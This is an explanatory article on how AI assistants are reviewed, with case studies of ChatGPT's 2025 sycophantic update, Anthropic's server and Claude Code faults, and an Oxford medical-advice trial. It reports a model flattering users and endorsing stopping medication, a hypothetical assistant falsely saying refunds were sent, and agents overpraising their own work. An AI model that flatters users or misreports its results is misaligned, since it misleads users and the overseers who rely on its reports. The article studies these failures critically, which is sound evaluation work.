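# How deployed AI assistants are reviewed, and whether their evaluators set fair tests

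## What a performance review of an AI assistant consists of

A performance review of an AI assistant is the whole procedure by which people judge it, before or after release. The review can include tests, use by experts and data from users, and it leads to a decision. An AI assistant is a computer system that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It combines a language model, which is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, with software that gives the model instructions, connects it to tools such as a search engine or a booking system, and stores information between exchanges. An assistant is deployed when the public or a company's customers use it, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

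### Models, products and reviewers

Some reviews judge a model alone, and others judge the product built around it. The same model can do well in one product and badly in another. Evaluators call the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory, in a test or in a product, the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that anyone who tests an "agent" (an assistant that takes actions over many steps) is testing the harness and the model together. A score for the model alone therefore gives a company only part of what it needs to know about its own chat window. Measurement also gets harder as a review covers more than the model. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each move, from model to system and then to several systems working together, adds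 sources of variance.

Before release, developers test an assistant mostly through offline evaluation, which uses prepared tasks and no real users. After an update, they rerun old tests to check that the assistant still does what it did before. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100 percent on these tests. Once people are using the assistant, its developer can run an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Developers also read complaints, ratings and records of conversations. None of this guarantees much, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both missed things in review that their users noticed.

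Developers do a large part of this work themselves. Customers, including governments, do some of it when they decide what to buy. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, has an agreement with a government testing centre to support evaluation during procurement. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, also test its systems or check its safety practices, but they depend on the developer for access. NPR reports that one of them, SecureBio, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, although a voluntary standard among evaluators lists 20 or more as the time an independent evaluation often needs.

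Some firms also review AI agents in the way they appraise staff. Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here’s How to Give One* describes a customer, Asymbl, that gives its AI agents job descriptions and performance targets, and whose sales staff go through one agent's emails line by line every week. Salesforce sells the platform that agent runs on, and the figures for what the agents earn come from Asymbl itself.

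### The steps, with 200 tickets

Official guidance describes how to run the test part of a review. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft, AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026. The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft and adds detail for third-party evaluators. The Network consists of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance covers only automated tests and not how to interpret the results, so whoever ordered the review still sets the pass mark and makes the decision.

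In a hypothetical case, an online furniture shop wants an outside vendor's assistant to handle its customer-service tickets, which are customers' written requests for help. The support manager will test the assistant on 200 old tickets for which the shop knows the right outcome.

A performance review has to begin with a statement of what is being judged. The International Network asks for a precise definition, with its scope and exclusions, before anyone picks a test. "Handles tickets well" is too vague, but a reviewer might write "settles the ticket under the shop's rules, without help from staff, and leaves the correct entry in the order system." Nobody can discuss construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure, without such a definition. The party that orders the review usually writes it, which means the developer for a launch and the buyer for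 a purchase. A vague definition helps the seller, since almost any good number will then support the claim. Vague definitions are also common. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

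The manager next has to choose her 200 tickets, and there are two good ways to do it. She can draw them at random from last quarter, so that the test resembles ordinary business. Or she can weight the test by what mistakes cost the shop, drawing half of the tickets from disputes over charges, where a wrong answer loses money. Suppose that with either method the assistant settles 95 percent of questions about where an order is, 85 percent of returns and 60 percent of disputes.

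| Kind of ticket | Random draw: tickets | Settled | Draw by cost: tickets | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 140 | 133 | 20 | 19 |
| Returns | 40 | 34 | 80 | 68 |
| Disputes over charges | 20 | 12 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 179 (89.5%) | 200 | 147 (73.5%) |

With a pass mark of 85 percent, the assistant passes on the random draw and fails on the draw by cost. Sampling error does not explain the gap, since the usual 95 percent margin is about four points either way for the higher score and six for the lower. Both scores were obtained honestly from the same assistant, but they measure different things. The random draw estimates how many customers will get their problem settled, while the draw by cost gives more weight to the tickets on which the shop can lose money. The vendor will naturally prefer the random draw. The manager can protect herself by choosing the draw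 that fits her stated purpose and fixing that choice before she sees a score. The International Network calls this preregistration and counts it as best practice. Evaluators document and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model.

Published benchmarks seldom follow such a deliberate procedure. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3 percent took their tasks entirely from readily available datasets and another 27 percent did so in part, while only 17.1 percent drew any tasks at random. One of their examples is a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. Its numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is a sensible way to find faults but is likely to underestimate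 everyday success.

Old tasks also carry a risk of contamination, which means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in material it can reach during the test. The shop's tickets are private, which reduces this risk unless the vendor has already trained the assistant on the shop's support archive. NIST (2026) has opened a voluntary programme that tests AI models on data it withholds from developers.

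Then someone has to set the test conditions, and very often this is the vendor, who knows the product best. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before they answer, and more reasoning generally raises both the score and the cost. If the vendor tests the model on the high setting but sells it on a cheaper one, the score doesn't measure the product customers get. Another condition is whether the model has internet access. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft treats this choice as particularly consequential, because a model may look up the answers.

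The vendor may also adjust the assistant's instructions until it handles the 200 tickets correctly. Some adjustment is fair, since an evaluator learns little about what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly, but the vendor has to use other data for it. The International Network calls failing to separate tuning data from test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators use 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and keep the rest for the final score. For the shop, that would leave 40 to 60 tickets and a margin of error of eight to ten points, too wide to separate 89.5 percent from a pass mark of 85. The manager would do better to give the vendor a separate batch for tuning and keep all 200 tickets for the final score.

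A scorer can be a program, another language model or a person. Programs are cheap and consistent but reject good answers that nobody foresaw. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. Language models can score free text, but evaluators need to check a sample of their verdicts against human ones. People are slow and expensive. The result also depends on what the scorer looks at. Suppose that in nine of the 21 tickets the assistant failed in the random draw, it told the customer that a refund was on its way when the payment system showed none. A scorer that reads only the conversation might well count 188 successes, while one that checks the payment system would count 179.

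The scoring rule also has to specify how many tries each ticket gets, since an assistant may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds from the chance that all of them do. At 75 percent per try, the chance of three successes in a row is about 42 percent. If the percentages above are each ticket's chance of success on any one try, and the tries are independent, then with three tries per ticket, about 199 tickets in the random draw would pass if one success is enough, and about 149 would pass if all three tries must succeed.

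But if the assistant fails on the same 21 tickets every time, both rules give 179. That is better for the shop, because staff can take over those kinds of ticket. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, argues for repeated trials because a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether failures are predictable or erratic.

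The manager's pass mark of 85 percent could come from the record of her human staff, which would at least give it a meaning. The Princeton University researchers point out that 90 percent accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work and inadequate when nobody does. An average also counts a clumsy sentence and a refund to the wrong account as one failure each. Anyone who sets the mark after seeing the score can choose it to get the result they want. A narrow pass may also be luck, since at a score of 89.5 percent the margin of error extends down almost exactly to the pass mark. Published results often omit such margins. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare systems.

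The decision can fall between yes and no. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing and fixing that comes before a developer decides on release. For the furniture shop, the rows of the table are more useful than the totals. The assistant could handle order questions, and perhaps returns, and leave disputes to staff. Both samples of tickets support that conclusion.

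### Scores as targets, and two kinds of self-report

If the shop now pays its vendor by the number of tickets closed, the vendor has a reason to make the assistant close tickets whether or not the customer's problem is solved. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: once people aim at a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what it stood for. One partial defence, recommended by an AI architect at Salesforce, is to count the cases that customers reopen. Another is to test both when the assistant should do something and when it should not, for instance by including tickets it should hand to a person and tickets it should not.

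One kind of self-reported result is the developer-reported score, a test result published by the company behind the system. The company chose to publish the score and may also have chosen the tasks, conditions and scorer, so somebody else needs to repeat the test to check it. The International Network advises evaluators to compare their early results with developer-reported scores and investigate large discrepancies. That is a good way to catch a faulty set-up, but it may also mean that a low result gets more scrutiny than one that agrees with the developer's.

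A system self-report is what a model says about its own behaviour, confidence or success, such as the message about the refund. Somebody has to look in the payment system to find out whether that message was true, because repeating the test does not show this. Self-reports are worth checking because, according to an Anthropic article on harness design, agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human observer would find it plainly mediocre.

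Faced with any verdict on an assistant, a reader can therefore ask:

1. Who chose the tests, and was the choice fair?
2. Why might the reported result differ from performance in real use?
3. What did the system or its developer gain from knowing the tests?

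## ChatGPT and Claude: reviews that missed what users noticed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of updates that passed review and then drew complaints from users. OpenAI's is about a version of ChatGPT that flattered people in April 2025. Anthropic has written one about server faults in August and September 2025, and another about changes to Claude Code, its assistant for programmers, in March and April 2026. In each case the developer chose the tests, decided on the release and later explained what had gone wrong, but has published few of the test results. Journalists and users have supplied some independent evidence, which doesn't always agree with the companies' accounts.

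### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In early 2025, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. Staff test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them into one candidate. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals can cover correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

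A candidate then goes through several kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be.
- Experts inside the company spend time talking to the model, in sessions they call "vibe checks". They judge whether it feels helpful and respectful, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.
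- Safety evaluations can block a launch. They mostly concern harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For its most capable models, OpenAI also tests for severe risks such as help with bioweapons, and has people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.
- A small A/B test compares users' ratings, their preferences between two answers, and their patterns of use.

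None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. The Model Spec discourages it, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but had not made that research part of the release process.

The April candidate did well in the offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the numbers over their impressions. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

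By then, users had posted many examples. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports that ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceding that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably added to the shift, because users can favour agreeable answers. If this is right, testing each change separately gave little protection. The company is less sure about the role of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

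The New York Times later published a less forgiving account. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the candidate, called HH internally, won its A/B test because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, warned that HH was sycophantic, but management released it anyway.

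OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If the Times is right, experts had named the fault before the launch. OpenAI can add a missing test, but that won't help much if managers overrule correct warnings. In both accounts, the A/B results outweighed the experts' judgement, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the biggest miss.

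There had also been signs before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation. OpenAI later restored the March version, which The Decoder notes was also sycophantic.

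### Why a preference test could not catch it

An A/B test of this kind measures whether people like a version's answers, so telling people what they like to hear raises the score even though it is a fault.

Suppose that 1,000 people describe a plan to the assistant, and ten of the plans are dangerous. The old version objects to those ten, and several of the people who proposed them press thumbs-down. The new version praises all 1,000 plans, and everyone is pleased. The new version scores higher, partly because of ratings from the ten people it served worst. Testing 100,000 people would only make OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because the measure is biased. The test lacks construct validity because OpenAI wanted to know whether the update was good for users but measured whether they liked it.

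User ratings also miss harm from bad advice, because people rate an answer when they read it and the harm comes later, often outside the conversation. OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Counting return visits covers a longer period but has the same bias toward flattery, since people may come back for it.

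The new reward signal further weakened the A/B test. OpenAI had trained the candidate partly on thumbs ratings, which were also one of the test's measures. The model had therefore already been trained to please users like those in the test, though this wasn't contamination in the usual sense because the users themselves were new. Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes have a similar weakness.

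OpenAI doesn't explain why users objected so soon after the full release, but there are two likely reasons. Flattery that is pleasant in one answer becomes tiresome, or alarming, when it recurs in every answer. And once everyone had the same version, people could post their conversations and compare them, which a small test group scattered among millions of users could hardly do. The public complaints also included judgements on answers given to other people, whereas the thumbs data recorded only how users felt about their own.

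A suitable offline test would have included known bad plans and false claims, and scored whether the model objected to them. Georgetown Law points to public datasets for measuring sycophancy, so OpenAI could have started with existing material.

### Server faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic began investigating in late August and found three bugs in the systems that run the model, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company had not meant to change Claude's behaviour.

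The first bug appeared on 5 August and misdirected some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent.

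The share of people affected was larger. About 30 percent of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too. One person could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. On Google's cloud service, the bug affected less than 0.0004 percent of Claude requests.

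The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug was harder to find. To write each token, Claude calculates how probable every candidate is and then picks from the likely ones. On some of Anthropic's hardware, a fast, approximate method of finding the likely candidates sometimes gave completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until Anthropic removed the workaround in late August, believing the underlying problem was fixed. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

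Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it releases changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these did not show the degradation, including that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Programming tests usually score the finished code, so a mistake the model makes and then fixes doesn't change the score, although a user would see it and lose time.

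Another reason is that the evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic writes that it relied on them too heavily. Anthropic has not published success rates for misrouted requests, but suppose they succeed 60 percent of the time and normal ones 80 percent. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, average success falls by 0.16 points. With 16 percent misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, which is still within the margin of error for a test of 500 tasks, about 3.5 points either way. The test could easily miss a fault that badly affected many individual users.

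Privacy rules slowed the investigation as well. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those they haven't submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they kept engineers from seeing many of the failures they were trying to reproduce. Users' reports described different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change.

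### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next set of faults was in Claude Code's harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes. None of them affected the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, so an evaluator who tested the models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

Claude Code has a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened delays on most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the loss and judged that users would accept it. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed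 on medium, perhaps only because people rarely change defaults. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the decision and called it the wrong trade-off.

Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the record of a session, so it can see why it made a particular edit. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming it cheaper and faster. A bug made the program clear reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made people's usage allowances run out faster.

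This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. But the fault appeared only when someone returned to a session after an hour away, and ordinary automated tests start a fresh session and don't wait that long. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

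Anthropic knew that its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote at greater length than the previous one. As one of several remedies, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. (In a tool call, the model uses a tool, for instance to open a file.) Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it had chosen, so it released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

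While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic took the line out on 20 April.

The earlier result was accurate for the first set of tests, but the second set produced a different result for the same product. Anthropic had reason to expect that a length limit would hurt performance on hard problems, because it had noticed that Opus 4.7 solved them better when it wrote at length. A fair test of the limit therefore needed plenty of hard problems. Anthropic has not said which tasks were in either set. If the first set was mostly regression tests that Claude nearly always passes, it could hardly have revealed a loss on difficult work.

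A test also needs enough tasks to detect a small decline. On a test of 50 tasks, a drop of three points is one or two extra failures, which are easy to miss. To distinguish 80 percent from 77 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence, an evaluator would need roughly 1,400 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks and the evaluator compares their results task by task.

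Anthropic doesn't say whether the 3 percent drop is in percentage points or how many evaluations were in the broader set. The number of evaluations matters because running more tests makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. An accident is less likely here because the drop appeared in both models. Anthropic lost little by removing the line, so it had good reason to act on evidence that would be too weak for a scientific claim.

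Anthropic's early public statements made matters worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Some customers felt "gaslit", and many suspected that the company was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. It also says it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the models, but Anthropic did deliberately choose a default that was slightly less intelligent in its own tests, although it announced the choice inside the product.

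### What users' own records add

Claude Code saves session logs on the user's computer, so customers can examine its behaviour without Anthropic's help. The fullest such analysis, benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links her to the account that posted a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page.

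The logs indicate that Claude had begun to edit code without first reading enough of it:

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to a file Claude had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

These are large changes in something that matters to programmers, and the logs are evidence of more than a user's mood. But they come from one group of projects, and Claude itself produced the analysis. The team also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March. The percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the first period, against nearly 15,000 in the last, so the "good" baseline rests on a small amount of work, possibly of a different kind.

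The dates don't fit either side's account well. Most of the fall came before 4 March, the date of the first fault that Anthropic admits. The analysis attributes the fall to a reduction in Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic had also begun to hide from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He did say that from 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, the model decided how long to think, which would have affected how much it reasoned. Cherny said this generally worked better than a fixed budget, and Anthropic's later account does not list it as a fault. The analyst answered that the problem persisted with that feature switched off and effort at its maximum. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this from the logs, because they don't contain the hidden reasoning.

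Some of the other outside figures are weaker than they look. Nolan cites the head of TrustedSec, a security firm, who said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in Claude's code quality. That single figure combines defects, security issues and completed tasks, and Nolan gives no details of how the firm calculated it. Nolan also cites Veracode, another security company, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks. The figures for two older Claude models were 51 and 50 percent, so this is hardly evidence of a sudden decline.

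An outsider could do better by giving the public version of Claude Code the same tasks every day. One independent group began doing this because of Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. With fixed tasks, changes in people's work habits don't affect the results. Daily results from a limited set of tasks will still be noisy, and the test will miss the March bug unless some sessions sit idle for an hour.

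User reports are good evidence that something may be wrong but much poorer evidence of the cause. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the blogger Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems, but that the fault lay in the harness rather than the models. The log analysis did not support the popular theory that Claude gets worse in American working hours. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was about 18 percent lower outside those hours than during them, although it varied a great deal from hour to hour. Satisfied users also seldom write in, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a fault is.

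How quickly user reports help depends on the fault. They helped OpenAI within about three days, because everyone received the flattering version at once and a single answer was often enough to reveal it. At Anthropic, different faults affected different people at different times, and in both episodes the company at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation. Anthropic says it was finally helped by reports sent through Claude Code's feedback command and by specific examples online that engineers could reproduce. To use such evidence, a company must be able to match a complaint to the version, settings and server that produced the answer.

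### What the companies promised, and what they did

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Add sycophancy tests to the release process; improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live service | Run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt |
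| Release | Let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B results are good; offer volunteers an early trial | Check for unexpected characters before deployment | Have more staff use the exact public version; release risky changes gradually |
| Users | Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Build better tools for investigating reports without sacrificing privacy | Explain product decisions in more depth on X and GitHub |

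OpenAI has published evidence that it kept the first of its promises. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports an offline sycophancy test on which lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its replacement as the fast option scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

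Those results are encouraging, but OpenAI reported them itself. It used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training and doesn't say whether the same scorer produced the test results. If it did, OpenAI again trained a model on the same measure it used to evaluate that model. The A/B result comes from real conversations, but OpenAI calls it preliminary and doesn't say how common sycophancy was to begin with.

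The card also doesn't give a score at which OpenAI would stop a launch, so outsiders can't tell whether sycophancy now blocks one in practice. A week earlier, Georgetown Law had noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. An addendum to the card describes further work on conversations with people in distress. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80 percent. But the commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI made ChatGPT's tone warmer again because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, and it aimed to raise the number of daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

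In September 2025 Anthropic promised to build more sensitive evaluations, yet in April 2026 it wrote that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use had at first reproduced the problems users were reporting. This doesn't prove that it broke its promise. The 2025 promises dealt with faults in the servers, and the new faults were in the harness, where continuous tests of the model would probably not have found them. But Anthropic drew too narrow a lesson from the earlier faults, since customers use the whole product, including the harness.

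Most of the April 2026 promises concern internal procedures, which customers can't observe. InfoQ reports one attempt to check, by a Reddit user who claimed that Claude Code's system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had reverted the change. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the line Anthropic had removed, so they may be other instructions that Anthropic never promised to remove. A commenter quoted in the same article complained more broadly that Anthropic publishes benchmark scores obtained with one system prompt and can then change the prompt without telling the people who relied on those scores.

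## Test scores and real use: medical advice and chatbot interfaces

Published scores usually come from testing a model directly, while customers use a product and have to make sense of its answers. Researchers have measured how much performance drops between the two. The clearest results come from medicine, where language models now do very well on licensing exams and many people already ask chatbots about their symptoms.

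### The Oxford trial

In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The choices ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

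The participants were 1,298 adults in the UK. They read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

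The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. They counted an answer as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

| A relevant condition appears in... | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's answer when it works alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

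The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people in the control group as for people with a model. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that need urgent attention. The groups did not differ significantly in the course of action they chose. About 43 percent of those answers were right, where guessing would give 20 percent, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

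The large drop was in naming conditions, from 94.9 percent on average for the models alone to under 34.5 percent for people using them. The models alone were right about where to go for help, which is what a patient most needs to know, in only 56.3 percent of cases on average, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people who used it. The scoring rule may also explain a little of the drop in naming conditions, because a longer list has a better chance of including one right answer. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, while the models mentioned 2.21 per conversation.

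### Where the conversations went wrong

In the table, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often when people described the case in their own words than when the models had the full text. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one. More than half of the total drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

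To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited what the model could usefully say. The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

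Participants then had to choose among the conditions the models suggested, only about a third of which were correct. The participants' own lists were hardly more accurate, at 38.7 percent, so they had not managed to pick out the correct suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls part of this problem a "preformulation gap". An exam question gives the model a case in which somebody has already decided which facts matter. Patients don't know which facts matter, so doctors have to ask. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history alone agreed with the final one. Exam questions leave out this questioning, as well as the end of the conversation, where the Oxford participants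 lost even more.

Existing tests would have been poor predictors of how well people did with these models. The Oxford researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60 percent, but in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it succeeded. MedQA scores and users' success rates were largely uncorrelated across scenarios and models.

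Having a second language model play the patient is cheaper than using human participants. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also unnaturally uniform, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their scores only weakly predicted real users' scores on choosing a course of action, and didn't predict their scores on naming conditions at all. Simulated users cause similar problems outside medicine. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment with retail tasks in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

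The trial has limits. The participants were not ill or frightened, and they were paid £2.25 each regardless of their answers. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help. The researchers registered their plan for the human trial in advance but added the tests of models alone and of simulated patients afterwards, to help explain the results.

### Newer models

The participants used the models between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. The Oxford researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too.

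Some later tests of newer systems did not involve real patients or members of the public. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports on one such study of OpenAI's health assistant, which was also published in Nature Medicine. Medical professionals wrote 60 cases from 21 fields and varied the details to make 960 queries. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, the assistant tended to recommend less urgent care when users played down their symptoms or mentioned relatives who did. It was also less likely to refer users with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line if they described a specific plan.

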